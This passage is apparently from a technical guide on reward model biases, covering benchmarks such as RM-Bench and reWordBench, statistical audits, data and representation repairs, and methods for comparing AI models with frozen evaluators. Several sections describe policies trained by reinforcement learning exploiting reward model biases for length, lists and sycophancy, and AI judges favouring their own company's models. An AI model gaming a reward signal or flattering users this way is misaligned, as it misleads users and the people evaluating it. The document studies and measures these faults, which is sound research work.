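where $s$ is an error common to all copies and $e_k$ is the copy's own error. The difference between two copies is $e_j - e_k$, so $s$ cancels, just as an offset cancels from a score gap. Averaging shrinks only the $e_k$. If $s$ is 1.5 and the copies' own errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, ten copies give an average with a standard error of 0.16 that is still wrong by about 1.5. A thousand copies would only make the wrong answer more precise.

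Eisenstein and colleagues found such errors even among models with different pretraining. In their helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble of five reward models, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Three of the five models produced a similar rise when used alone. In the researchers' explanation, ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples, but far from the training data all the models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

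Some shared errors come from the labels. If the labellers favoured long answers, every copy learns to score long answers higher, and so does a Bayesian last layer fitted to the same comparisons. Fresh labels can expose a shared error, provided the new labellers don't make it too. For example, if the reward model predicts that 80% of people will prefer a list to a paragraph and only 55% do, a reliability diagram for pairs of that kind will show the error, even when the copies agree closely. A diagram for all pairs together might not, since lists may be rare in the test set.

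## Finding features that move the score for the wrong reason

When every copy of a reward model scores long answers too high, the cause is often a pattern in the training comparisons. If the preferred answers tend to be longer, the model learns to give longer answers higher scores, whether or not length influenced people's choices.

### How an accompanying feature enters the score

Suppose labellers care only about correctness, and the correct answer is the longer one in 80% of pairs. The network measures length exactly but recognises the correct answer only 75% of the time. If these two cues err independently, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the network adds log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 to the score of the answer that looks correct and log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to the score of the longer answer. The longer answer therefore scores higher when the cues disagree.

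| What the reward model uses | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Accuracy when the longer answer is correct half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Length and apparent correctness | 80% | 50% |
| Apparent correctness only | 75% | 75% |

The worse model has higher held-out accuracy here because length is also evidence of correctness in the held-out pairs. A reliability diagram wouldn't reveal the problem because the model's predicted probabilities match its accuracy, at 92% when the cues agree and 57% when they disagree. The scores become misleading on responses where length is more weakly linked to correctness, and selecting responses for high scores tends to weaken that link.

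Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) found in *reWordBench* that in every maths pair in the first RewardBench, the correct solution puts the final answer in a LaTeX box and the wrong solution puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats lowered reward models' accuracy from above 95% to as little as 73%.

### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers can find features that move the score for the wrong reason by changing one feature of a response, keeping the meaning the same, and scoring both versions. The difference between the two scores is the feature's effect on that response. The prompt-dependent offset cancels because both versions answer the same prompt. Repeating this on a few hundred responses gives the average effect and shows how much it varies.

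*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. A reward model gave a score of 4.48 to the correct statement that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the statement wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a vague clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong statement raised the score to 4.66, an increase 19 times as large as the drop caused by the error.

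A tester can measure how much a feature moves the score by changing only one response in a pair. If a reward model adds 0.5 points for any list, turning one response into a list moves the score gap by 0.5, but turning both into lists leaves the gap unchanged. Changing both responses tests whether the model still scores the better one higher when they look unfamiliar.

### Style against substance

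RM-Bench covers 1,327 prompts in chat, code, maths and safety. For most of them, the same model, GPT-4o, wrote both the correct and the incorrect response. GPT-4o also produced each response in three styles: a short summary, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

| Reward model | Correct response has the richer style | Same style | Incorrect response has the richer style |
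|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

A model whose scores didn't depend on style would have about the same accuracy in all three columns. The Skywork model had the highest average of the nearly 40 tested, but it did worse than guessing when the incorrect response had the richer style. Its accuracy in that column was 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code. SOLAR has the opposite bias and tends to score shorter, plainer responses higher.

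Reward models have improved a lot since 2024. The newer Skywork-Reward-V2 averages 92.8% on RM-Bench. The average weights each column equally, so the model's accuracy in the last column must be at least 78%. But the benchmark tests only for length and Markdown biases, so a developer could remove those two and leave others in place.

The low figures in the last column may also make the problem look worse than it is. The short correct chat answers average 40 tokens and the detailed incorrect ones more than 400. Someone who doesn't mind one factual slip might reasonably prefer the longer answer because it gives more information.

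### Rewriting without changing the meaning

reWordBench tests many more features. Wu and colleagues applied 28 transformations to RewardBench pairs and rescored them with ten of the best reward models of the time. Some of the changes are mechanical, such as putting ten quotation marks around the text. Others imitate ordinary noise, such as typos, paraphrases and repeated translation into Spanish and back. Most change both responses, so the better one should still win.

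Accuracy fell substantially for every kind of reward model tested, in some cases to below 50%. The ranking of models was fragile too, as the scalar model with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations. A reward model trained for the study lost 5 to 12 percentage points of accuracy under paraphrasing, depending on the section of RewardBench, and 9 to 22 points under the other transformations.

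Some of the tests are a poor guide to ordinary use. One adds the comment "bad" to every line of correct code and "good" to every line of wrong code, which users are unlikely to do. The loss from paraphrasing and typos is more worrying than the worst results, because both will be common in the text a frozen evaluator scores. However, another language model wrote the paraphrases, and the team checked only a few of them by hand.

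### Length, confidence and agreement

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran similar tests on five reward models, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. For each school maths question, they compared an incorrect answer (184 words on average) with a correct one (171 words) and a wordier version of the correct one (477 words).

An older reward model from 2023 was at chance with the ordinary correct answers but usually picked the wordy ones over the incorrect answers. Several of the newer models had the opposite problem and often scored a shorter incorrect answer above a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have gone too far. (A language model with 8 billion parameters wrote the wordy versions, so some may contain new mistakes that deserve a lower score.)

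The results on confidence were more uniform. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers only, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it, which is the reverse of what a user would need.

Agreement with the user is harder to isolate, because an answer that agrees with a false belief also differs in content from one that corrects it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) handles this by comparing average scores. For each prompt in which a user states a misconception, it samples 64 responses that agree and 64 that correct the user, and scores them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on a significant portion of the prompts, across several kinds of reward model. They may also differ in length or warmth,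 so this is evidence that the models reward sycophantic answers, but weaker evidence that they do so because of the agreement itself.

A cleaner test, used in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), asks for an evaluation of the same text and changes only whether the user says they like or dislike it. The study also fitted a reward model to preferences from the language model Gemma, which had judged responses by Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models. The reward model gave sycophancy a positive weight, even though those principles discourage it, because the bias was already in Gemma's labels.

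### Preferences inherited from the base language model

Some of a reward model's preferences come from its backbone. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. They gave each model 54 questions, half like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half asking for the worst thing, and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer.

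The Llama-based models ranked words about agency, such as "success" and "capability", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", lower. On average, the Gemma models' ten best answers included 5 words about relationships and none about agency, while the Llama models' ten best included 3.67 about relationships and 2.33 about agency. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing.

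These models had different developers and training data, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained a Llama with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma with 2 billion on the same 77,000 comparisons, with identical settings and the Bradley-Terry loss. The difference in values was largest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stayed about the same. With another dataset, the two became close after roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on a third backbone, Qwen, still differed from both after that many.

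This is likely because few comparisons are about such values. When labellers choose between two pieces of code, their choice gives no information about whether freedom matters more than love, so training on it is unlikely to change what the backbone already contains about those values. One-word answers are an artificial test, though, and the experiment doesn't measure how much the difference affects the scores of ordinary full-length responses.

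Rewriting a response can't reveal this kind of bias, because changing "love" to "freedom" changes the meaning. Retrained copies with the same backbone would probably share the bias. A developer can look for it by training two reward models with different backbones on the same comparisons, then reading the responses whose score gaps differ most between the models.

### A statistical audit

Testing many features on many models will turn up some apparent effects by chance. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure that accounts for this. The procedure uses ten changes, five to the prompt and five to the responses. The prompt changes add quotation marks, spaces around punctuation, a random username, a random web link, or typos. The response changes substitute synonyms, add length, add Markdown, translate the text into another language, or combine translation with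 added length and Markdown.

1. Take pairs in which the better response is known, and use the logistic function to turn each score gap into the predicted probability that people prefer it.
2. Make one of the ten changes to every pair, rescore, and subtract the new probability from the old one. A positive difference means the model has become less confident in the better response.
3. Test whether the average difference could be chance. If the change has no systematic effect, each difference is as likely to be negative as positive, so flip the signs at random $B$ times and count the $c$ cases where the result is at least as extreme as the real one. The p-value is $(c+1)/(B+1)$.
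4. Calculate the effect size, which is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences.
5. Correct for running ten tests.
6. Report a vulnerability if the result is significant and the effect size is above a margin that the user chooses.

Suppose six pairs lose 12, 8, 5, 10, −1 and 4 percentage points. There are 64 ways to assign the signs, and two give a total at least as large as the observed one, so the exact p-value is 2/64, or 0.03. The average loss is 6.3 points and the standard deviation is 4.7, which gives an effect size of 1.35. Unlike a t-test, this sign-flip test doesn't assume that the differences are normally distributed, and Zang and colleagues found that such differences often aren't.

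The correction is a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported vulnerabilities. With ten tests and a limit of 5%, the standard version sorts the p-values and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $0.05k/10$. If the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.03, and the rest are much larger, it reports three vulnerabilities, because 0.03 is above the fourth threshold of 0.02. The audit's version relaxes the thresholds for a group of changes, such as those to responses, when the data suggest that many of that group's effects are real. If an estimated half of the group's changes have no effect, the fourth threshold doubles to 0.04 and the fourth result is also reported.

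The team audited 26 models on each section of RM-Bench. The table gives some of the effect sizes for chat, and an asterisk marks a significant loss of confidence.

| Reward model | Username | Typos | Longer | Markdown | Synonyms | Translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19* | 0.27* | −0.38 | −0.49 | 0.45* | 0.55* |
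| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.51* | 0.39* | −0.20 | −0.11 | 0.38* | 0.74* |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | −0.16 | 0.07 | 0.77* | 0.91* | 0.27* | 0.46* |

Confidence fell significantly in 22 of the 26 models after translation, in 20 after synonym substitution, and in only four after the responses were lengthened. Length bias could still be common, because the audit lengthens both responses, so a fixed bonus for length cancels out.

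The significance results near the threshold look unreliable. An effect of 0.11 is counted as significant for Qwen3-8B, but an effect of 0.19 is not for the Skywork model in the first row. If both models scored the same pairs, the larger effect should normally have the smaller p-value, and the correction doesn't obviously explain the reversal.

Zang and colleagues conclude that reward models are robust in maths and code but brittle in chat and safety. A possible alternative explanation for the maths and code results is that many of the models they tested were close to guessing on RM-Bench's pairs in those subjects, so their confidence had little room to fall. The more accurate Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B shows significant losses in both subjects.

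Effect sizes are also hard to compare between models. Shrinking a gap from 2 to 1 lowers confidence by 15 percentage points. If another model gives the same rankings with scores ten times as large, the gap shrinks from 20 to 10 and its confidence hardly changes. Effect size also measures how consistent a loss is rather than how severe. A model that loses 30 points on only a tenth of pairs has an effect size of 0.33, whereas one that loses about 1 point on every pair can have an effect size above 2.

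### What the audit predicts about training

The team also tested whether the audit predicts problems in reinforcement learning. They chose five low-risk and five high-risk reward models and trained two policies with each. One policy learned from ordinary prompts, and the other from prompts and responses with the audit's changes added. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' answers, with instructions to ignore style, length and language.

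Policies trained under the changes won less often when the reward model's risk was higher (rank correlation −0.88). The change in the reward model's accuracy barely predicted how often they won (−0.26, well within chance). This is a good reason to look at the whole distribution of score gaps instead of counting reversed pairs.

The correlation would probably be lower among a random set of reward models, because choosing five from each end of the range leaves out those in the middle. The training also used the same kinds of change as the audit and prompts from the same benchmark. Since the experiment compared each policy only with its own twin, a reward model could do well in it and still train a poor policy.

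### What passing shows

A pass means only that the tests detected no loss in the reward model's confidence under ten particular changes, on one set of prompts. With 129 pairs, the number of chat prompts in RM-Bench, a test at the 5% level detects an effect size of 0.22 about four times in five, so it will often miss smaller effects. Correcting for multiple tests makes detection harder still. To claim that a model is robust, a developer should check that the upper end of the confidence interval for the loss is below the chosen margin. This takes more pairs than a test that simply finds no loss.

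A model that gives every response the same score would pass the test easily. A model that rewards flattery would also pass, because none of the ten changes adds flattery. The test is also one-sided, so it doesn't penalize the Skywork-Reward-V2 model for becoming more confident under Markdown and extra length, even though these increases show that its score gaps depend on presentation.

The rewrites can change more than the feature being tested. In the paper's example of added length, the original answer correctly works out that if the first of the month is a Monday, the 23rd is a Tuesday. The longer version miscounts and concludes that it is a Wednesday. In the synonym example, the original calls a Danish pork dish "roast beef" and the rewrite removes the mistake. The reward score should change in both cases. Reading fifty rewrites before running any test would show how common such changes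 are.

### Whether people want the feature

People may like lists, detail and a confident tone. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* tended to choose longer documents, perhaps for good reason. A reward model that ignored everything people like about presentation would predict their preferences less accurately.

A feature's effect on the score is a bias if it doesn't match the feature's effect on people's preferences. If turning an answer into a list raises its score by 1.5 points, about 82% of people shown both versions should prefer the list. There is nothing to correct if they do, but if only 60% prefer it, the matching gap is 0.41 points, and about 1.1 points of the effect come from something other than people's preference for the list. This calculation works only if the reward model's gaps are calibrated for the people being asked. It should also be done separately for different kinds of prompt,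 since people who want a list of ingredients may not want a list in a letter of condolence.

People's choices are not a good enough standard for judging confidence and agreement, because users may well enjoy hearing that they are right when they are wrong. Fein and colleagues therefore judge hedging by correctness. An unhedged correct answer should score highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and an unhedged wrong answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) takes a similar approach to agreement, labelling whether each user claim is valid, how much is at stake and how open the question is. An evaluator can then penalise agreement with a false claim about a drug dose but not agreement that a film was dull.

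There is no such standard for whether "freedom" should outrank "love". The best a developer can do is ask the people who will use the system, and at least avoid letting the ranking depend by accident on the choice of backbone.

### Repairing the training data

In the example at the start, length gets no weight if the longer answer is correct in exactly half of the pairs. A developer can get closer to this balance by adding pairs in which the longer answer is worse, or by writing a short and a long version of the same answers. Overcorrecting creates the opposite bias. If the longer answer is correct in only 40% of pairs, each long answer loses log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points. Some recent reward models may have come to penalise wordy answers in this way.

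Wu and colleagues tried a more general version. They paraphrased every training response and added a term to the loss:

$$\big(r(y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(y) - r(\tilde y)\big)^2,$$

where $s$ is the human rating of response $y$, $\tilde y$ is its paraphrase, and $\alpha$ was 10. The new term penalises any difference between the scores of the two versions. This reward model learned from ratings, but the term could be added to the Bradley-Terry loss in the same way.

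| Section of RewardBench | Standard model, original pairs | Standard model, transformed pairs | With the new term, original pairs | With the new term, transformed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The term improved accuracy on transformed pairs in three of the four sections but lowered it on the original pairs in all four. Someone who looked only at the original benchmark would have rejected the repair. The term also helped with changes unrelated to paraphrasing. When the two models each picked the best of 64 responses, an AI judge preferred the new model's choices in up to 59% of cases. The judge was the same language model that had written the paraphrases, so it would be worth checking this result with human judges.

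### Separating the feature from the rest of the score

Another approach gives length its own part of the score during training and drops that part afterwards. But the comparisons may not determine how much of the score to attribute to length. If longer answers in the data are also more complete, attributing their higher scores to either length or completeness can predict people's choices almost equally well.

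A reward model that scores verbosity separately can still score correctness inaccurately. Nemotron-340B-Reward returns a separate score for each, but Liu and colleagues found that its correctness scores clearly separated good responses from bad ones only in the safety section. In maths and code, the scores for good and bad responses overlapped heavily.

*From Constitutions to Control* builds the whole score from named features, so a developer can see that sycophancy has a positive weight and penalise it, or forbid positive weights for all undesirable features. Stronger penalties made the effect of the user's opinion smaller than in the comparison models, but did not eliminate it.

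Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to avoid having to name each bias in advance, because corrections for a single bias such as length generalise poorly. They keep the Bradley-Terry formula but compute each score as a sum of a few non-negative features, and training pushes the weights of unneeded features towards zero. They report that this reduces overoptimisation. It isn't clear, though, why it would remove a misleading feature that predicts the labels well. In the example at the start, length is the best predictor, so a model that keeps only the most useful features would keep it.

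### Correcting the score afterwards

If the reward model is already frozen, the simplest way to correct for length is to subtract a penalty for each extra word, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding that scores rise with length up to about 100 tokens and then flatten, so a constant penalty per word would keep lowering the scores of longer answers after length had stopped raising them. Fein and colleagues add that a correction fitted to all prompts together may not work among answers to a single prompt, which are what best-of-N selection compares.

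Their own method changes the internal state $h$ from which the final layer computes the score. They average $h$ over wordy answers and over concise ones, subtract, and scale the result to length 1, which gives a direction $p$. They then remove that direction from every response:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p^\top h)\,p.$$

Because the score is $w^\top h + b$, this lowers it by $(w^\top p)(p^\top h)$, the part that came from direction $p$. The method needs few labelled examples and no retraining. It significantly reduced biases towards length, confidence and answer position, without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. After the correction for hedging, the reward models scored plain answers above hedged ones on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, and below them where they had not.

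It did not work well for sycophancy or for a tendency to favour the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues suggest that these depend on context in a way that no single direction captures. That makes sense for sycophancy, because agreeing with the user is good or bad depending on whether the user is right.

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Beigi and colleagues, who found that length and sycophancy occupy nearly the same region of a reward model's internal states, and that training a policy to exploit one also increased the other. If a developer penalises only length, training may push the policy further towards agreement or a confident tone. The tests for every feature are therefore worth rerunning after any repair, even for features that showed no problem before.

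## Comparing AI models with a frozen evaluator

Comparing two AI models involves averaging the evaluator's scores for each model over hundreds or thousands of prompts. Averaging reduces the random errors in the scores, so they matter less here than when judging single responses. If the evaluator is biased towards lists and one model writes more of them, averaging doesn't reduce that model's advantage.

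### The procedure

1. Fix the evaluator. Record the exact version of its weights and the input template, meaning the text and markers that surround the prompt and the response.
2. Choose the prompts at random from the intended use, before seeing any scores.
3. Get a response to every prompt from both models, with the same length limit and instructions.
4. Score both responses and subtract B's score from A's, which gives one gap per prompt.
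5. Report the average gap with a 95% interval of $\pm\,1.96\,s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the gaps and $n$ is the number of prompts.

Suppose that on 500 prompts the gaps between model A's and model B's scores average 0.30, with a standard deviation of 2. The 95% confidence interval is then 0.30 ± 0.18, so the evaluator scores A's responses higher on average. Subtracting within each prompt also removes that prompt's offset. If a team instead treated the two averages as coming from separate sets of prompts, and scores varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 5, the interval would be 0.30 ± 0.62 and the same difference would look like chance.

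If each model writes several responses per prompt, the team should first average each model's scores within each prompt, so that $n$ is still the number of prompts. The interval reflects only the random variation from sampling prompts and responses. It supports a claim about this evaluator's scores on similar prompts, but not yet a claim about what people prefer.

### Mean gap and win rate

The average gap and the win rate can favour different models. Suppose A's score minus B's is +6, −1 and −1 on three prompts. The average gap is +1.33, which favours A, but B's response scores higher on two of the three prompts. A third summary uses the logistic function to convert each gap into a predicted probability that A's response is preferred, then averages those probabilities.

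| Summary | Original scores | All scores doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap | +1.33 | +2.67 |
| Share of prompts where A scores higher | 33% | 33% |
| Average predicted preference for A | 51% | 41% |

A few extreme prompts can determine the average gap. The +6 might come from a single answer by B that broke off mid-sentence. The win rate counts any gap, even one of 0.01, as a full win. The average predicted preference is the natural estimate of how often people would choose A, but it depends on calibration, as the last column shows. It seems best to report the average gap and the win rate together and, where they give different rankings, to read the responses with the largest gaps.

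### Reward models in place of voters

*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used two reward models in place of human votes on 18 leading AI models. Each of the 18 models answered every question once. The open-ended questions came from Chatbot Arena and covered coding, maths, specialist knowledge and everyday requests. Arena, the organisation that runs the site, trained its own 32-billion-parameter reward model on more than five million human preferences. The other reward model was a public Skywork-Reward-V2 model with 8 billion parameters.

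To turn scores into votes, the team divided all the scores in a domain by their standard deviation and applied the logistic function to the gap between two responses. The division changes the unit of the gap, so if the standard deviation is 3, a raw gap of 3 becomes a 73% preference instead of 95%. The team treated the 15% of pairs with the smallest gaps as ties and dropped them. They also marked a pair as "both bad" if even its better response scored very low compared with the rest of the domain. That step compares scores across prompts, so an arbitrary offset in a prompt's scores could cause good answers to be marked as bad.

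The team had real votes for some of the Arena questions, and they checked how often each reward model gave the higher score to the response the voter chose.

| Domain | Pairs | Arena's reward model | Public reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Maths | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Specialist knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

The public model's 57% in coding has a margin of about plus or minus 7 points, so it may be barely better than guessing, even though the Skywork-Reward-V2 family did very well on public benchmarks. Arena's model has two advantages: it has a larger backbone, and it was trained on votes from the same site. A team comparing coding assistants needs its own evaluator's coding figure, because an average over domains would hide a result like this one.

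Random errors on single pairs can average out in a ranking, but here low agreement distorted the rankings considerably. Rankings from Arena's reward model alone had correlations of 0.85 to 0.87 with the site's public leaderboards in coding, maths and specialist knowledge. With the public reward model, the correlations were 0.51, 0.54 and 0.25 respectively. On everyday requests, the two reward models' rankings had a correlation of only 0.25 with each other. When the researchers resampled the 500 everyday questions and ranked the AI models with Arena's reward model, the 95% interval for a typical model's rank was only one place wide. That interval reflects only the choice of questions, and the choice of evaluator affected the rankings far more.

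*DualEval*'s full method also uses right-or-wrong results from ordinary benchmarks. With these included, swapping the reward model changed the rankings much less (correlations of 0.84 to 0.99). Most of this stability seems to come from the benchmark results. With the public reward model, the weaker evaluator, the combined ranking was almost the same as the ranking from the benchmarks alone, so including that model neither harmed nor improved the ranking much.

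### Correcting the win rate with human labels

Prediction-powered inference can correct the evaluator's win rate using a small sample of human judgements. People judge some of the responses that the evaluator has scored, and the team measures the error in the evaluator's win rate on those responses. The team then subtracts that error from the evaluator's win rate on a much larger set.

Suppose the evaluator gives model A a win rate of 62% on 10,000 prompts. On another 400 prompts from the same source, the evaluator gives 61% and human judges give 54%. The evaluator is 7 points too high there, so the corrected win rate is 62 − 7 = 55%.

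The 95% interval has to allow for chance in both samples. If evaluator and people disagree on a share $d$ of the 400 prompts, it is

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{d - 0.07^2}{400} + \frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{10{,}000}}.$$

With disagreement on 30% of prompts, this gives ±5.4 points. The 400 human labels alone would have given 54% ± 4.9, so using the evaluator makes the estimate less precise. With disagreement on 15% of prompts, the interval is ±3.9, which is more precise than the labels alone. The two methods are equally precise when disagreement is about 24%. In *DualEval*'s test, even Arena's reward model disagreed with voters on about 26% of the coding and everyday pairs.

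Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoid the loss by giving the evaluator a weight λ:

$$\text{win rate} = 54\% + \lambda\,(62\% - 61\%).$$

A weight of 1 gives the 55% above, and a weight of 0 ignores the evaluator. The best weight is

$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{human}, \text{evaluator})}{(1 + n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{evaluator})},$$

where $n$ is the 400 human-judged prompts, $N$ is the 10,000 others, and the covariance comes from the 400. With large samples, the tuned estimate is never less precise than the human labels alone.

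| Method | Evaluator and people disagree on 30% | Disagree on 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 54% ± 4.9 | 54% ± 4.9 |
| Correction with full weight | 55% ± 5.4 | 55% ± 3.9 |
| Tuned correction | 54.4% ± 4.5 (λ = 0.39) | 54.7% ± 3.5 (λ = 0.69) |

Treating the evaluator's 10,000 verdicts as human votes would give 62% ± 1, a clear win for A. But at 30% disagreement, all three intervals that account for the disagreement include a tie.

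The savings in human labels are modest. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) shows that the fraction of labels the tuned method saves equals the square of the correlation between the evaluator's verdicts and people's. In the example, the method needs 15% fewer labels when the evaluator and people disagree 30% of the time, and 49% fewer when they disagree 15% of the time. In the paper's tests on Chatbot Arena votes, off-the-shelf reward models saved 8% to 12% of labels, and GPT-4 saved 12%. Fine-tuning one reward model on votes about other AI models raised its saving from 8% to 25%. Without human labels, even the fine-tuned model gave win rates with large errors.

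When each label is one person's opinion, the results in the right-hand column of the table are close to the best possible, because even a perfect evaluator would disagree with at least 16% of single labels, by the earlier estimate of label errors. Adding evaluator verdicts doesn't remove this limit, because beyond a certain point nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400 human-judged prompts. A team can find out whether the method is worthwhile by estimating the correlation from a small pilot sample.

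The same correction works for Bradley-Terry rankings of many models. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) ranked 20 language models from a few human votes and many verdicts by GPT-4o-mini. The tuned method was as precise as using 20% to 25% more human votes. In another experiment in the paper, on models that predict how well mutated proteins function, the full-weight version did worse than laboratory measurements alone.

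Boyeau and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if the human-judged prompts don't represent the rest. Suppose a team collects labels only on coding prompts. If the evaluator is 2 points too high on those and 12 points too high on letters and essays, the correction will be far too small for a mixed set. Labelling only the pairs with small score gaps causes a similar problem, unless the team weights the labels to compensate. A separate correction for each domain would help, but 100 labels per domain give an interval of about ±11 points at 30% disagreement.

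### Learning the correction from earlier models

A newly released model has no human votes yet, so *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) estimates the evaluator's error on it from the errors on earlier models. Suppose that for 19 earlier models, the error (people's win rate minus the evaluator's) ranged from −9 to +1 points. As in conformal prediction, if the new model is like the others, there is a 90% chance that the evaluator's error on it lies between the smallest and largest of the 19. If the evaluator gives the new model a 62% win rate, the interval for people's win rate is 53% to 63%.

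One test used 280,737 Chatbot Arena comparisons that had both a human vote and a prediction from a reward model trained by Arena. Two methods were used to calculate a 90% interval for the win rate of each of 73 AI models. When the predictions were treated as votes, only 19% of the intervals contained the win rate from human votes. When each model's interval was instead based on the reward model's prediction errors for the other models, the intervals contained the human win rate for 92% of the models and were typically 3.2 percentage points wide.

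The evaluator was usually off by only a point or two, but with about 8,000 comparisons per model, the uncorrected intervals were even narrower. An evaluator this good can separate two models whose win rates differ by 10 points, but scoring more prompts won't let it settle a difference of 1 point.

The weak point is the assumption that the new model is like the earlier ones. The test left out one model at a time and used all the rest, including models released later, so it doesn't show how well errors on old models predict errors on new ones. Tan and Zrnic suggest calculating a second interval once some human labels for the new model are available, using those labels, and keeping only the range where the two intervals overlap. If each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value, the overlap has at most a 10% chance of missing it.

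### Checking with a second evaluator

Teams without human labels often repeat the comparison with another evaluator. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) tested this check with language models as judges. Five judges from three companies compared the responses from 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes on nine AI models. The rank correlation between a judge's ranking and the human ranking ranged from 0.17 for one judge to 0.89 for two others.

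The human votes showed a clear winner in 23 pairs of AI models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both picked the right winner in the same 22 pairs and the wrong one in the other. GPT-6 Luna picked a clear winner in 14 pairs and was right in 7 of them. Accepting a winner only when Luna agreed with one of the other two gave 7 right answers out of 8, but left the other 15 pairs undecided.

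Agreement therefore helped only by filtering out a bad judge. Someone without human labels wouldn't know which judge was bad, or whether two agreeing judges were both wrong. On 16 of the 23 pairs, Luna failed to reproduce the human result reliably at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts. The study is small and none of the judges is a scalar reward model, but *DualEval*'s two reward models disagreed in much the same way.

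### Training and testing on the same evaluator

If one of the models was trained on the evaluator's scores, comparing their scores is not a valid way to tell which model people prefer. Suppose the evaluator adds 1 point to any answer that contains a list, whether or not the list is useful, and training on its scores raises the share of a model's answers with lists from 10% to 50%. The model's average score rises by 0.4 points even though its answers are no better. Testing on new prompts shows the same increase, because the fault is in the evaluator.

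Reinforcement learning is the most obvious way to optimize a model against the evaluator, but a developer may also have used the evaluator to filter the training data, label pairs for DPO, or choose among checkpoints. Choosing among checkpoints is the mildest of these, but it still inflates the result. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each average gap has an independent standard error of 0.1, the highest-scoring one will appear about 0.19 points better than it is. Retesting it on fresh prompts removes this part of the error, but not the advantage of a checkpoint that won because it writes more lists and the evaluator favors them.

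Reward models with the same pretraining share some of their errors, so switching to a model similar to the training evaluator helps less than it seems to. Two reward models fitted to the same comparisons probably share errors too. It is better to reserve a test evaluator with a different backbone and different labels, and never to use it for choosing anything. Errors common to most reward models would still go undetected.

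The evaluator may also be related to one of the models being compared. In Han and Kim's experiment, three of the five judges favoured models from their own company more than human voters did, Haiku did the opposite, and Luna favoured Anthropic's models instead of OpenAI's. They also cite an analysis by Arena in which most of twelve judges favoured their own responses and those of sibling models. Before such a comparison, it is worth testing separately whether a reward model favours responses from the language model it was built on.

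Human labels on the trained model's own responses can still correct the result, because they measure the evaluator's error on those responses. A correction learned from earlier models that weren't trained against the evaluator can't do this, because the training makes the new model different from them and the evaluator's error on it is likely to be larger.

### Changed templates and new kinds of response

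Small technical changes can also invalidate a comparison. The score usually comes from the last token, so a stray line break or a missing end marker can change it. If only one model's responses have this problem, it affects the difference between the models' scores. A length limit has a similar effect, because an evaluator that processes only the first 4,000 tokens scores a longer answer as if it ended there.

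A team can easily detect changes in the evaluator by storing a few hundred responses with their scores and rescoring them before each comparison. If the scores have moved by more than rounding error, the weights, the template or the software has changed, and the team should rescore both models' saved responses. Comparing a new model's scores with last year's published average is not safe, even if the prompts are the same.

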